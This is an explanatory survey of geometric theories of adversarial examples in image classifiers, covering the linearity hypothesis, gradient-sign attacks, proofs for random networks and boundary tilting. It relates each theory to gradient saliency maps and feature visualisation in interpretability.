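# Geometric theories of adversarial examples and what each implies for interpretability

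## What an adversarial direction is, and what would make it a feature

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is usually a neural network, a program with many numerical settings that training adjusts using labelled examples, and the input is usually an image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda, then mislabels a second picture that looks identical to a human eye. Researchers have studied the effect since 2013 without eliminating it, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still treat it as an unsolved problem in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

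Several of the proposed explanations are geometric, meaning that they concern the shape of the regions into which a network divides the space of possible images. They matter for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how, because some of its best-known tools rely on the same calculation as the attacks. Those tools should show the changes that fool a network if these changes reflect something it has learned about the world. Otherwise, the tools' output may contain a lot of noise that researchers should filter out.

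### Images as points, and the distance to the decision boundary

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. It is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and any change to the image moves the point. An adversarial direction is the direction in which an adversarial change moves it.

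The classifier computes a score for each class from the point that represents an image, and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the surface where their scores are equal. An adversarial example lies just across such a boundary from a natural image.

Researchers usually measure how far an image has moved by either the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values) or the largest change to any single pixel value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, the customary limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per value, or about 0.03. Changing every value by that much gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, whereas two images of random noise are typically about 23 apart. Neither measure quite matches the difference a person sees, and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser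 (2020), leaves the choice of measure as an open question.

How close the boundary is depends on how steep the scores are. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score rises as each pixel value rises. As an arrow in the image space it points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the steepness. Take the margin, meaning the winning class's score minus its rival's. If the margin is a linear function of the image, f(x) = w·x + b, its gradient is w everywhere and the distance to the boundary is exactly

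distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖,

the margin divided by the gradient's length. A margin of 2 and a gradient of length 10 put the boundary 0.2 away. With a gradient of length 1 the same margin would put it 2 away. So a comfortable lead in score does not protect an image if the score falls steeply enough.

Real networks are not linear, so for them the formula is an approximation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned it into an attack that treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to where that approximation puts the boundary, and repeats from the new image until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the changes it found averaged 0.19% of the image's length. The shortest possible change meets the boundary at right angles, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses that property to check whether an attack has found the shortest one. When the limit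 is on the largest change to any one input value, the formula divides by the sum of the gradient's absolute values instead of its Euclidean length.

### The data manifold

Natural images take up very little of this space, and a point picked at random looks like television static. Researchers commonly assume that natural inputs lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with digits. Moving along the surface for one digit rotates or shifts that digit, while moving to another surface can change which digit it is.

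In a simple example, all the data lie on a flat horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional input space. The sheet is the data manifold, so directions along it are on-manifold and the vertical direction is off-manifold. The codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the manifold, is 3 − 2 = 1. One class occupies the right half of the sheet and another the left half. A classifier computes the margin x + 10z, where x is the distance to the right of the dividing line and z is the height above the sheet, and answers "right" when the margin is positive. It classifies every point on the sheet correctly because z is zero there.

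Take a data point at x = 2. Its margin is 2 and the gradient has a length just over 10, so the boundary is about 0.2 away, as in the calculation above. An attacker who stays on the sheet has to travel 2, ten times as far. The shortest route runs within six degrees of the vertical, and tests on natural data would not reveal this route because every natural point has zero height. The theories disagree about why a trained network would give so much weight to height.

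Real images have very high codimension. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of a single CIFAR-10 class lie on a manifold of about 20 dimensions, which leaves some 3,050 of the 3,072 dimensions off the manifold. They also get roughly 20 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that networks usually receive as 150,528 numbers each. Their method tends to underestimate when samples are scarce, so 20 is better read as a lower bound, but even a few hundred dimensions would leave most directions off the manifold. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that higher codimension gives an attacker more directions for leaving the data. A robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube around the manifold. That tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, while the training data cover only the manifold.

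Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether attacks leave the manifold. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts so that they knew the manifold exactly. The point on the manifold nearest to each adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles. The changes looked like random noise. Stutz and colleagues then forced the attack to stay on the manifold, which they approximated with a generative model for handwritten characters and pictures of clothing. They still found errors, though with more difficulty, and these changes looked like meaningful edits, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. The images were small and simple, and two years later Serban and colleagues still thought there was too little evidence to say that adversarial examples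 in general lie off the manifold.

### The 2013 finding and the "pockets" guess

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues began the modern study of adversarial examples with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would produce a wrong class. The search reliably succeeded, and on ImageNet the altered images looked identical to the originals. Random noise caused far fewer errors, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. Networks with a different design, or trained on different examples, often misclassified the same altered images.

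They first guessed that the errors come from "pockets" scattered through the space. Random sampling almost never hits a pocket, yet the pockets are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so one lies close to almost every image. Similarly, every number on the number line has fractions as close to it as you like, but a number drawn at random is almost certain not to be a fraction.

If adversarial examples lie in pockets of error, an adversarial direction leads into a flaw of one particular learned function, and someone studying what the network has learned about pandas could ignore it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that different networks misclassify the same adversarial image. According to Serban and colleagues, the conjecture lasted about a year, until *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed large regions of error instead.

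### Attacks and interpretability tools follow the same gradients

Most attacks work on the loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a repeated step that became standard:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL) ].

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image, then moves each pixel value up or down by a small amount α, according to the gradient's sign. If this moves a value beyond the allowed limit, the attacker brings it back within the limit (the operation Π), then repeats these steps.

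Adversarial training produces a robust network by running such an attack during training and fitting the network to the altered images with their correct labels. It adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimise the average over the data of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where L is the loss, x is the original image, y is its correct label, and the maximum is taken over all permitted changes δ.

Making networks robust to attack partly works, but it lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones in *VanillaBench*. The most robust of the 98 trained for CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The best ordinary network classified 99.5% of unaltered images correctly.

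A gradient explanation starts from almost the same calculation as the attack. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the image and displayed its magnitude at each pixel as a brightness map. They explained that the bright pixels are those that need the least change to affect the score the most, which are also the pixels an attacker would want to change. The map uses only the size of each gradient entry, whereas Mądry's attack uses only the sign. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method in this form.

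Feature visualisation optimises an input over many steps instead of one, often starting from random noise, to activate a chosen unit or class strongly, so that a person can see what the unit responds to. It is in effect an attack without a limit on distance, which causes problems. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential guide to the technique, warns that without constraints on the image "we end up with adversarial examples", which are noisy, fine-grained patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a viewer. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar patterns from optimising images towards a concept such as "cat" or "boat". *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies feature visualisation to image generators, calls drift towards such noise the technique's central failure. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) connects the patterns with the network's lack of robustness.

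The usual remedies are to penalise fine-grained patterns, jitter the image between steps, or search only among images that a separately trained generator can produce. These make better pictures, but they also add assumptions about what an image should look like, and with a trained generator it can be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study. People who use these remedies have already decided that part of what the network responds to is not worth seeing, and whether they are right depends on what adversarial directions are.

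### Three senses in which a direction can mean something

The flat sheet example shows that "feature or artefact?" is a badly posed question, because a direction can be a feature in one sense and not in another. The classifier responds ten times as strongly to height as to position, so height is a used direction, meaning that the output changes when height changes. Height is not a predictive direction, one whose value helps to identify the correct class of fresh, unaltered data, because all the data have the same height. Height is a recognisable direction if a person sees a change of meaning along it, and only people looking at the inputs can settle that.

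A direction can easily have some of these properties without the others. If the sheet is tilted slightly, so that its height rises by one unit for every hundred units to the right, height predicts the class perfectly on natural data. But shifting the height of a point at x = 2 by a few hundredths is enough to reverse the class it indicates. Height is now a non-robust feature, which matters a great deal for experiments on adversarial images with wrong labels. The classifier has not changed, and a person might still see nothing.

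Robustness does not guarantee recognisability either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks involved matched people's choices about half the time. That rate is weak evidence by itself, because on every image one of the two networks had to agree with the person and the other had to disagree. A better comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not involved in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images were chosen to be contentious, so the gap could well be smaller on ordinary photographs.

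By definition, the network uses every adversarial direction, since the attack would not work otherwise. The direction may also be predictive or recognisable to people, and an artefact in the strict sense is one that is used but is neither of these. One researcher may call a direction a feature because it is predictive while another calls it an artefact because people can't recognise it, even if they agree on every measurement. Each theory therefore needs a separate assessment for each of the three senses of "feature" (used, predictive and recognisable). Someone forecasting how a network will behave on altered inputs needs every used direction, including artefacts, while someone studying what the network has learned about pandas can drop the artefacts but has to keep the predictive directions, even those that people can't recognise.

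## The linearity hypothesis: many small changes that add up

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy offered the first detailed alternative to the pockets guess in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks have adversarial examples because their scores respond too linearly to the input, whereas earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity. The argument relies only on a weighted sum, so it applies to simple classifiers as well as deep networks.

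### The sum

Take a linear score w·x, in which the classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. Raising a pixel that has a positive weight raises the score, and so does lowering a pixel that has a negative weight. If the attacker gives every change the sign of its weight, the score rises by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

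where m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however many pixels there are, but the total shift grows with their number. Suppose the weights average 0.1 in size and ε is 0.01, so that each pixel moves the score by about 0.001. With 100 pixel values the total is 0.1. With the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture it is about 150.

Image files often store each value in 256 steps, so they discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a good classifier should give the same answer despite changes that small, but that in a linear classifier the changes can add up to a different answer when they all shift the output in the same direction.

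The same arithmetic explains the weakness of random noise, which Szegedy's group had noticed in 2013. When the changes have random signs, most of them cancel, and if the weights are of similar size, the total shift is typically about ε·m·√n. The attacker's chosen signs are therefore about √n times as effective as random ones, a factor of 28 for a 28 by 28 image and 388 for an ImageNet picture.

### The fast gradient sign method

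Many parts of a deep network are nearly linear, although the network as a whole is not. For example, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Designers choose such parts because they make networks easier to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they also make networks easy to attack.

If a network is close to linear around an image x, its loss L after a small change η is roughly

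L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The last term is a sum of n products ηᵢgᵢ. With each ηᵢ limited to between −ε and ε, a product is largest when ηᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The most damaging change is therefore

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation. It is equivalent to one step of Mądry's later attack with the step size set to the full perturbation limit. It is exact for a linear classifier with two classes.

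The method worked well on the networks of 2014. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a one-layer classifier to 99.9%. A deeper maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is easy to see, though the digits remain readable. On ImageNet, a much smaller change of ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, moved GoogLeNet from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

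One successful step is decent evidence that the network is nearly linear over that step, because if the gradient had turned sharply along the way, the attack would have gone in the wrong direction. Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the network's scores for one digit as they varied ε. The scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the network kept misclassifying the digit over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occur in tiny pockets.

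For contrast, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for a strongly nonlinear classifier, a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. The attack still produced a 55.4% error rate on MNIST, but the network's average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. The network was also a poor classifier, and attempts to train deeper versions that resisted attack ended in high error on the training data.

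Training the maxout network on one-step adversarial examples cut its error rate against the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry's group later found that networks trained this way still fail against attacks that take several smaller steps, so the improvement is little evidence of general robustness.

### Does a bigger image make the attack easier?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, agreed that the attacker's shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, but rejected the conclusion that this makes larger images easier to attack. The score of the unaltered image is also a sum over pixels, so it should grow too. If both grow at the same rate, the shift stays the same size relative to the score.

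They tested this on the task of telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 by interpolation, which multiplies the number of pixels by 51, and added a little noise to both sets. Then they trained a linear classifier at each size, and both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make the classifiers get 99% of the test digits wrong, they needed changes with a Euclidean length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread over all the pixels, both lengths come to about 0.16 per pixel, and the altered digits looked equally distorted.

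Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of images that have no adversarial examples, even though the classifier is linear and the input has 10,000 dimensions. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave near-zero weights to the left half and equal weights to the right half. An attacker who follows those weights has to turn the whole right half grey before reaching the boundary, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes.

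Which side is right depends on how the weights relate to the image. Here, m is the size of a typical weight, s is the size of a typical pixel value, and the score omits any constant term.

If the weights have nothing to do with the image, the products wᵢxᵢ are as likely to be negative as positive. Most of them cancel, and the score has a typical size of m·s·√n. The attacker's shift is ε·m·n, with no cancellation, so the ratio of shift to score is

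(ε / s) · √n.

This grows with the size of the image, by a factor of 28 for n = 784 and 388 for n = 150,528. With s = 0.5, an attacker needs to change each pixel by about 0.018 in the small image and 0.0013 in the large one. The change in the large image is about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

If the weights match the image's structure, bright areas tend to have positive weights and most of the products have the same sign. The score is then c·m·s·n, where c is the fraction left after cancellation, and the ratio is ε/(c·s), which doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

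Enlarging a digit by interpolation replaces each pixel with about 51 near-copies, and a classifier trained on the enlarged images learns weights with the same smooth pattern. The image's score and the change an attacker can make to it both grow about 51-fold. Tanay and Griffin's test therefore shows that extra pixels do no harm by themselves when the weights match the image as well as before. It doesn't show what happens when a network also gives weight to patterns that natural images barely contain. Those weights add little to a natural image's score but a lot to the change an attacker can make, and a trained network could easily have some of them alongside weights that match natural images.

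Experiments on deeper networks fit this mixed picture. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* tested ordinary networks on photographs of dogs and churches.

For that 2024 paper, the researchers trained a separate network on the same pictures at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Vulnerability rose with resolution, while their estimate of the data manifold's dimension hardly changed. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested networks trained to resist attack. Every network in the comparison was most robust at a resolution somewhat above the one used in training, even though a larger picture gives the attacker more changes to add up under a fixed limit per pixel. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training removes much of the weight on patterns that natural images lack. But the two experiments also differ in design, since the second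 changed the resolution only at test time.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Weights drawn at random, without any training, have nothing to do with the images. For a linear score without a constant, the distance to the boundary divided by the image's length ‖x‖ equals |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the weights and the image. In d dimensions two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d. A change of length ‖x‖/√d is then enough to reverse the answer, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* notes that a much shorter change almost never reverses it.

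A series of proofs extends this to random networks with several layers. Because these networks are untrained, their outputs can't be judged correct or incorrect, so an adversarial example here means a small change to the input that flips the sign of the output.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves the result for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Following the gradient flips the output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof holds for any distribution of inputs, including ones that another classifier could handle robustly, so the vulnerability comes from the network rather than the data.

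Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied much wider networks and showed why one step is enough. With inputs scaled to length √d, the output is, with high probability, around 1 in size and the gradient's length is roughly constant, whatever the dimension. The gradient also hardly changes over distances that are short compared with √d. A straight step of roughly constant length therefore carries the output past zero, and that step is tiny next to the input. In simulations of networks with one hidden layer, the step flipped the output's sign for every sampled input once the dimension and the width both exceeded 50. They describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis.

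Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to networks with any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths, again because these networks compute functions that are very close to linear. They also found that the result fails if the number of layers grows fast enough with the input dimension, because a random network then gives almost the same output for every input and has no nearby boundary to cross.

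Near-linearity may not be necessary to prove the result. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved the result for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, using the geometry of high-dimensional rotations. The proof doesn't require the network to be nearly linear, but it gives no method for finding the adversarial example. The 2026 paper on convolutional networks showed that a single gradient step can find one in networks with smooth units.

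Random networks have learned nothing, so their adversarial directions cannot be learned features. A successful attack by itself is therefore not evidence that a direction reflects something about the world. Adversarial directions in trained networks may have a different origin, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

The available numbers are weak evidence at best. The DeepFool attack on GoogLeNet needed changes averaging 0.19% of the image's length, close to the figure of about 1/388, or 0.26%, for a random linear score with as many inputs. But GoogLeNet chooses among a thousand classes, which gives an attacker many boundaries to aim for, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with images scaled to length 28 so that the formula for random networks predicts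 a distance of about 1. For most digits they found adversarial examples a few units away, so the trained networks were more robust than the formula predicts, but not by a large factor.

### Measuring the boundary in many directions at once

The linear argument implies that adversarial examples fill broad regions, because a change only needs a large enough component along the gradient to fool the network. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how broad these regions are in trained networks.

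They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest change that altered the network's answer. They then repeated the search, each time requiring the new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, for up to 50 directions per image. They compared ordinary and robust versions of two network designs. The table gives the accuracy of one design, ResNet-50, after changes of a given Euclidean length along the first and tenth directions.

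| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Robust, 1st direction | Robust, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

In the ordinary network, a change of length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions was enough to fool it on every image.

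Paiton and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the directions they had found, to see whether the boundary was farther away between them. The distance mostly grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, with occasional exceptions. These figures cover only the mixtures that reached a boundary before some pixel left its permitted range, and in the ordinary network that could be as few as 40% of them. Even so, an image with nearby errors in dozens of perpendicular directions is not just close to a few isolated pockets of error, and Paiton and colleagues count the result against that guess.

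Adversarial training reduced the boundary's curvature, meaning how sharply it bends. The difference between ordinary and robust networks was larger in the subspaces that the attack had found than in randomly chosen ones.

This need not contradict the linearity hypothesis, because a boundary's flatness and a score's steepness are separate properties. If networks fail because they are too linear, robust ones should be less linear, so a flatter boundary might seem to be evidence against the hypothesis. But in the flat-sheet example, the margin x + 10z has a flat boundary, and dropping the weight on height keeps it flat while putting it ten times as far from the data.

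The attack works only if the score falls steeply relative to the margin, and steadily enough for the small shifts to add up. The longer distances in the robust networks mean that the score falls more slowly relative to the margin, as the argument requires. Flatter boundaries would count against the argument only if "too linear" referred to the shape of the boundary.

Goodfellow and colleagues themselves explained why nonlinearity can still help against adversarial examples. With the right training, a network with a hidden layer can learn a score that levels off around the training images and changes in the space between them. A linear score cannot do this because its slope is the same everywhere.

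### What the direction reveals

For a linear classifier, the most damaging direction is given by the weights, or by their signs when the limit on the change applies to each pixel separately. The classifier plainly uses this direction. But small changes add up this way for any weights, so we can't tell from this whether the direction is also predictive or recognisable.

In the examples above, the direction is both predictive and recognisable for the black and white classes, but arises by chance alone in an untrained network. The linear classifier for 3s and 7s falls somewhere in between. Its error rate is 1.6%, so its weights clearly carry information about the digits, yet Goodfellow and colleagues thought a person would not readily connect the pattern of weights with either digit. Tanay and Griffin disagreed, pointing out that the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. They also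 doubted that such visible, smooth changes are the same phenomenon as the fine-grained noise that fools GoogLeNet.

The weights of an accurate linear classifier, taken as a whole, always form a predictive direction, because the classifier's score predicts the class. But the part of that direction that lets a small perturbation change the classification can still be an artefact. In the flat-sheet example, nearly all of the direction is height, which predicts nothing, and only the small remainder is predictive. In a deep network, accuracy doesn't guarantee that even the whole gradient is a predictive direction, because the gradient varies from image to image.

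Errors shared between networks are better evidence that some of the direction is learned. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task arrive at similar weights because learning algorithms pick up what generalises. They made adversarial digits with a maxout network and tested other classifiers on them. When a one-layer linear classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. Agreement that high would be surprising if each network had its own accidental weights. But it could also come from a bias that the training methods share, so it doesn't show that the shared part of the direction predicts anything.

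Gradient explanations can mislead when read pixel by pixel. A small change to an image can change its classification through thousands of individually negligible contributions, so the brightest spots on the map may account for little of the effect. Feature visualisation has a related problem. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. Averaged over the ten classes, 75.3% of attempts produced an image that the network assigned to the chosen class, though the images still looked like noise. They suspected that the rich patterns in other researchers' fooling images came from the search procedure, since small contributions can add up to a misclassification without such patterns.

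## Boundary tilting: decision boundaries that lean along directions in which the data barely vary

Tanay and Griffin rejected the argument that larger images are easier to attack. They proposed instead that a decision boundary lies close to correctly classified images because it leans. The boundary separates the classes well where there are data, but it extends into the empty space around the data manifold, where it can run almost alongside the data. A small step off the manifold can then cross the boundary, although a random step of the same size usually doesn't.

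This can happen even when the boundary is perfectly flat, so Tanay and Griffin worked out the mathematics for linear classifiers.

### The deviation angle

They measured how far a boundary leans by comparing it with an upright one, the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier. This classifier averages the training images of each class to get two mean images, or centroids, i and j, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer centroid. Its boundary lies halfway between the centroids, at right angles to the line joining them.

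Now take any other linear classifier, with a weight vector c of length 1 and a constant c₀. The signed distance of an image x from its boundary is d(x) = c·x + c₀. The mirror image of x is

m(x) = x − 2·d(x)·c,

which is the nearest point that the classifier assigns to the other class with equal confidence. Mirror images give a strict test: a classifier has no adversarial examples if mirroring turns each class exactly into the other. The images with a noisy left half and a black or white right half pass this test, since mirroring swaps black for white and leaves the noise alone.

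Few real problems pass, so Tanay and Griffin also defined a strength for the adversarial examples that affect a class:

strength = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ).

The strength is zero if the mirror image of centroid i coincides with centroid j. If the mirror image is very close to centroid i instead, a tiny change is enough to reverse the classification, and the strength approaches a right angle.

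When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the centroids, the strength is the angle between c and the line joining the centroids, which Tanay and Griffin call the deviation angle, δ. Let h be half the distance between the centroids. Centroid i is h·cos δ from the boundary, so i and its mirror image m(i) are 2h·cos δ apart. Mirroring preserves the distance to the midpoint, so i, j and m(i) all lie on a circle whose diameter is the line from i to j. The triangle they form therefore has a right angle at m(i), and the side from m(i) to j is 2h·sin δ long. The ratio in the formula is therefore tan δ, and its arctangent is δ.

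Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, restated this as a distance. For two classes of equal size, the average distance from the images to the boundary is

½ · ‖j − i‖ · cos δ,

counting misclassified images as negative. No linear boundary beats the nearest-centroid one on this measure. The flat-sheet classifier, with its margin of x + 10z, leans by about 84 degrees, which leaves it a tenth of the distance it could have had.

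### A large tilt changes few labels

A boundary can lean a long way without losing accuracy. Let u be a direction along which the data vary a lot and z a direction along which they vary little, and let the classifier's score be

cos θ · u + sin θ · z.

Tilting the boundary along z means increasing θ. If every image has z = 0, the score is cos θ · u. Its sign stays the same for any θ below 90°, so every image keeps its label while the boundary moves closer to the images.

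If z varies slightly, some labels change. Suppose that the data form a bell-shaped cloud centred on the boundary, with variances v_u and v_z. To find the share of points that change sides, stretch the z axis until the cloud is round. A line turning about the centre of a round cloud sweeps over a share of the points equal to the angle it turns through divided by π. The stretching converts an angle θ into arctan(√(v_z/v_u) · tan θ), so tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes this share of the labels:

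(1/π) · [ arctan(√(v_z/v_u) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v_u) · tan θ₁) ].

In Tanay and Griffin's example, v_u is 1, v_z is 0.000001, and the boundary tilts from 10% to 90% of a right angle, or from 9 to 81 degrees. The square root in the formula is then 0.001, and the two tangents are 0.158 and 6.31. The formula gives about 0.006/π, so 0.2% of the labels change. If u points along the line between the centroids, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to them. Tilting from 9 degrees to 99% of a right angle would change 2% of the labels and bring the boundary about 63 times closer.

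Tilting a decision boundary along a direction in which the data have very low variance barely changes test accuracy. Whenever such directions exist, an accurate classifier has similar alternatives that are almost as accurate but far easier to fool.

### Overfitting as the cause

Tanay and Griffin attributed tilted boundaries to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training examples that don't recur in new data. When a few stray training images fall on the wrong side of an untilted boundary, tilting it along a direction in which they happen to differ from the rest can often put them on the right side.

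Their experiments used the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, and varied its regularisation, a penalty on the length of the weight vector. Their 2018 article explains how this penalty controls the tilt. An image's score is its distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. When the penalty keeps the vector short, all the scores are small, and the training loss falls whenever an image moves further from the boundary. Training then maximises the average distance, which favours the nearest-centroid direction. When the vector is long, only images on or near the wrong side add to the loss, so training tilts the boundary to fit them.

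Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise and kept the labels. Nothing in a noise image indicates its label, so no classifier can get below 2.5% error on new data. With regularisation, the classifier had a training error of 2.2% and deviated from the nearest-centroid direction by only 0.032 of a right angle. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the noise, and deviated by 0.97 of a right angle. It could fit the noise because a flat boundary in 10,000 dimensions can separate a few hundred random images however they are labelled, but the fit did not carry over to new noise images.

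The unregularised classifier also had strong adversarial examples. Although it was linear, the changes that fooled it were barely visible and fine-grained, much like those that fool GoogLeNet.

They trained the classifier on the 3s and 7s of MNIST at seven levels of regularisation, each ten times weaker than the one before. The deviation grew steadily from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle. Test error was lowest at the fourth level. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero while test error rose, as expected with overfitting.

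They also checked how each classifier distributed its weight across directions. They set aside the direction between the centroids and sorted the other 783 into 27 groups, from the most varied to the least. At the second, third and fourth levels, most of the remaining weight was on high-variance directions. At the three weakest levels, it shifted to low-variance ones, and the weight vector began to look like random noise. The most accurate classifier used each group roughly in proportion to the spread of the data. No classifier leaned along the groups with the least variation, because a direction needs some variation before it can help to fit a stray image. Overfitting therefore can't explain a lean along a direction with no variation, such as height above the flat sheet.

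Tanay and Griffin also trained classifiers on rescaled images. They tried normalisation, a common method that gives every pixel the same variance, and whitening, which does this for every principal direction of variation. With the regularisation set for the best accuracy in each case, the test errors were 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly lower than with the original pixels. Yet both boundaries leaned further than those of all seven earlier classifiers for 3s and 7s. With normalised pixels, an attacker could change the classification by altering pixels near the edge of the picture, away from the digit. With whitening, a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them until they dominated the weights.

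The table collects these deviations. The last column applies the cosine formula, taking the classes as equal in size.

| Classifier | Deviation, as a share of a right angle | Average distance to the boundary, relative to the nearest-centroid classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Half-noise images, 5% corrupted, regularised | 0.032 | 99.9% |
| Half-noise images, 5% corrupted, unregularised | 0.97 | 4.7% |
| 3s and 7s, strongest regularisation | 0.048 | 99.7% |
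| 3s and 7s, weakest regularisation | 0.92 | 12.5% |
| 3s and 7s, normalised pixels | 0.95 | 7.8% |
| 3s and 7s, whitened | 1.00 | almost 0 |

The classifiers for the rescaled digits did well on new digits, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that overfitting is the cause. The penalty failed because it applied to the weights in rescaled units, where a weight on a direction in which the data barely vary can be small even if it is huge in pixel units. Tanay and Griffin concluded that this kind of regularisation works only when it acts directly on the pixels. Most layers of a deep network act on features computed by earlier layers, so penalising their weights may not prevent tilting either.

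### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin sorted adversarial examples by comparing a classifier's deviation angle with that of the most accurate linear classifier for the task:

- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself, and occurs because real classes are rarely exact mirror images of each other.
- Type 1 affects classifiers that lean no further than the most accurate one. Here some lean is the price of better accuracy.
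- Type 2 affects classifiers that lean further than that. Some other classifier is at least as accurate and harder to fool.

They split their verdict on interpretability in the same way. The changes behind types 0 and 1 can be read as the best features available to a linear classifier, though they are not the true features that distinguish the classes. The classifier uses this direction, which is predictive, and for the 3s and 7s they thought it was recognisable too. Type 2 changes come from overfitting and are "largely meaningless". The excess lean is an artefact because the classifier uses it even though it is neither predictive nor recognisable.

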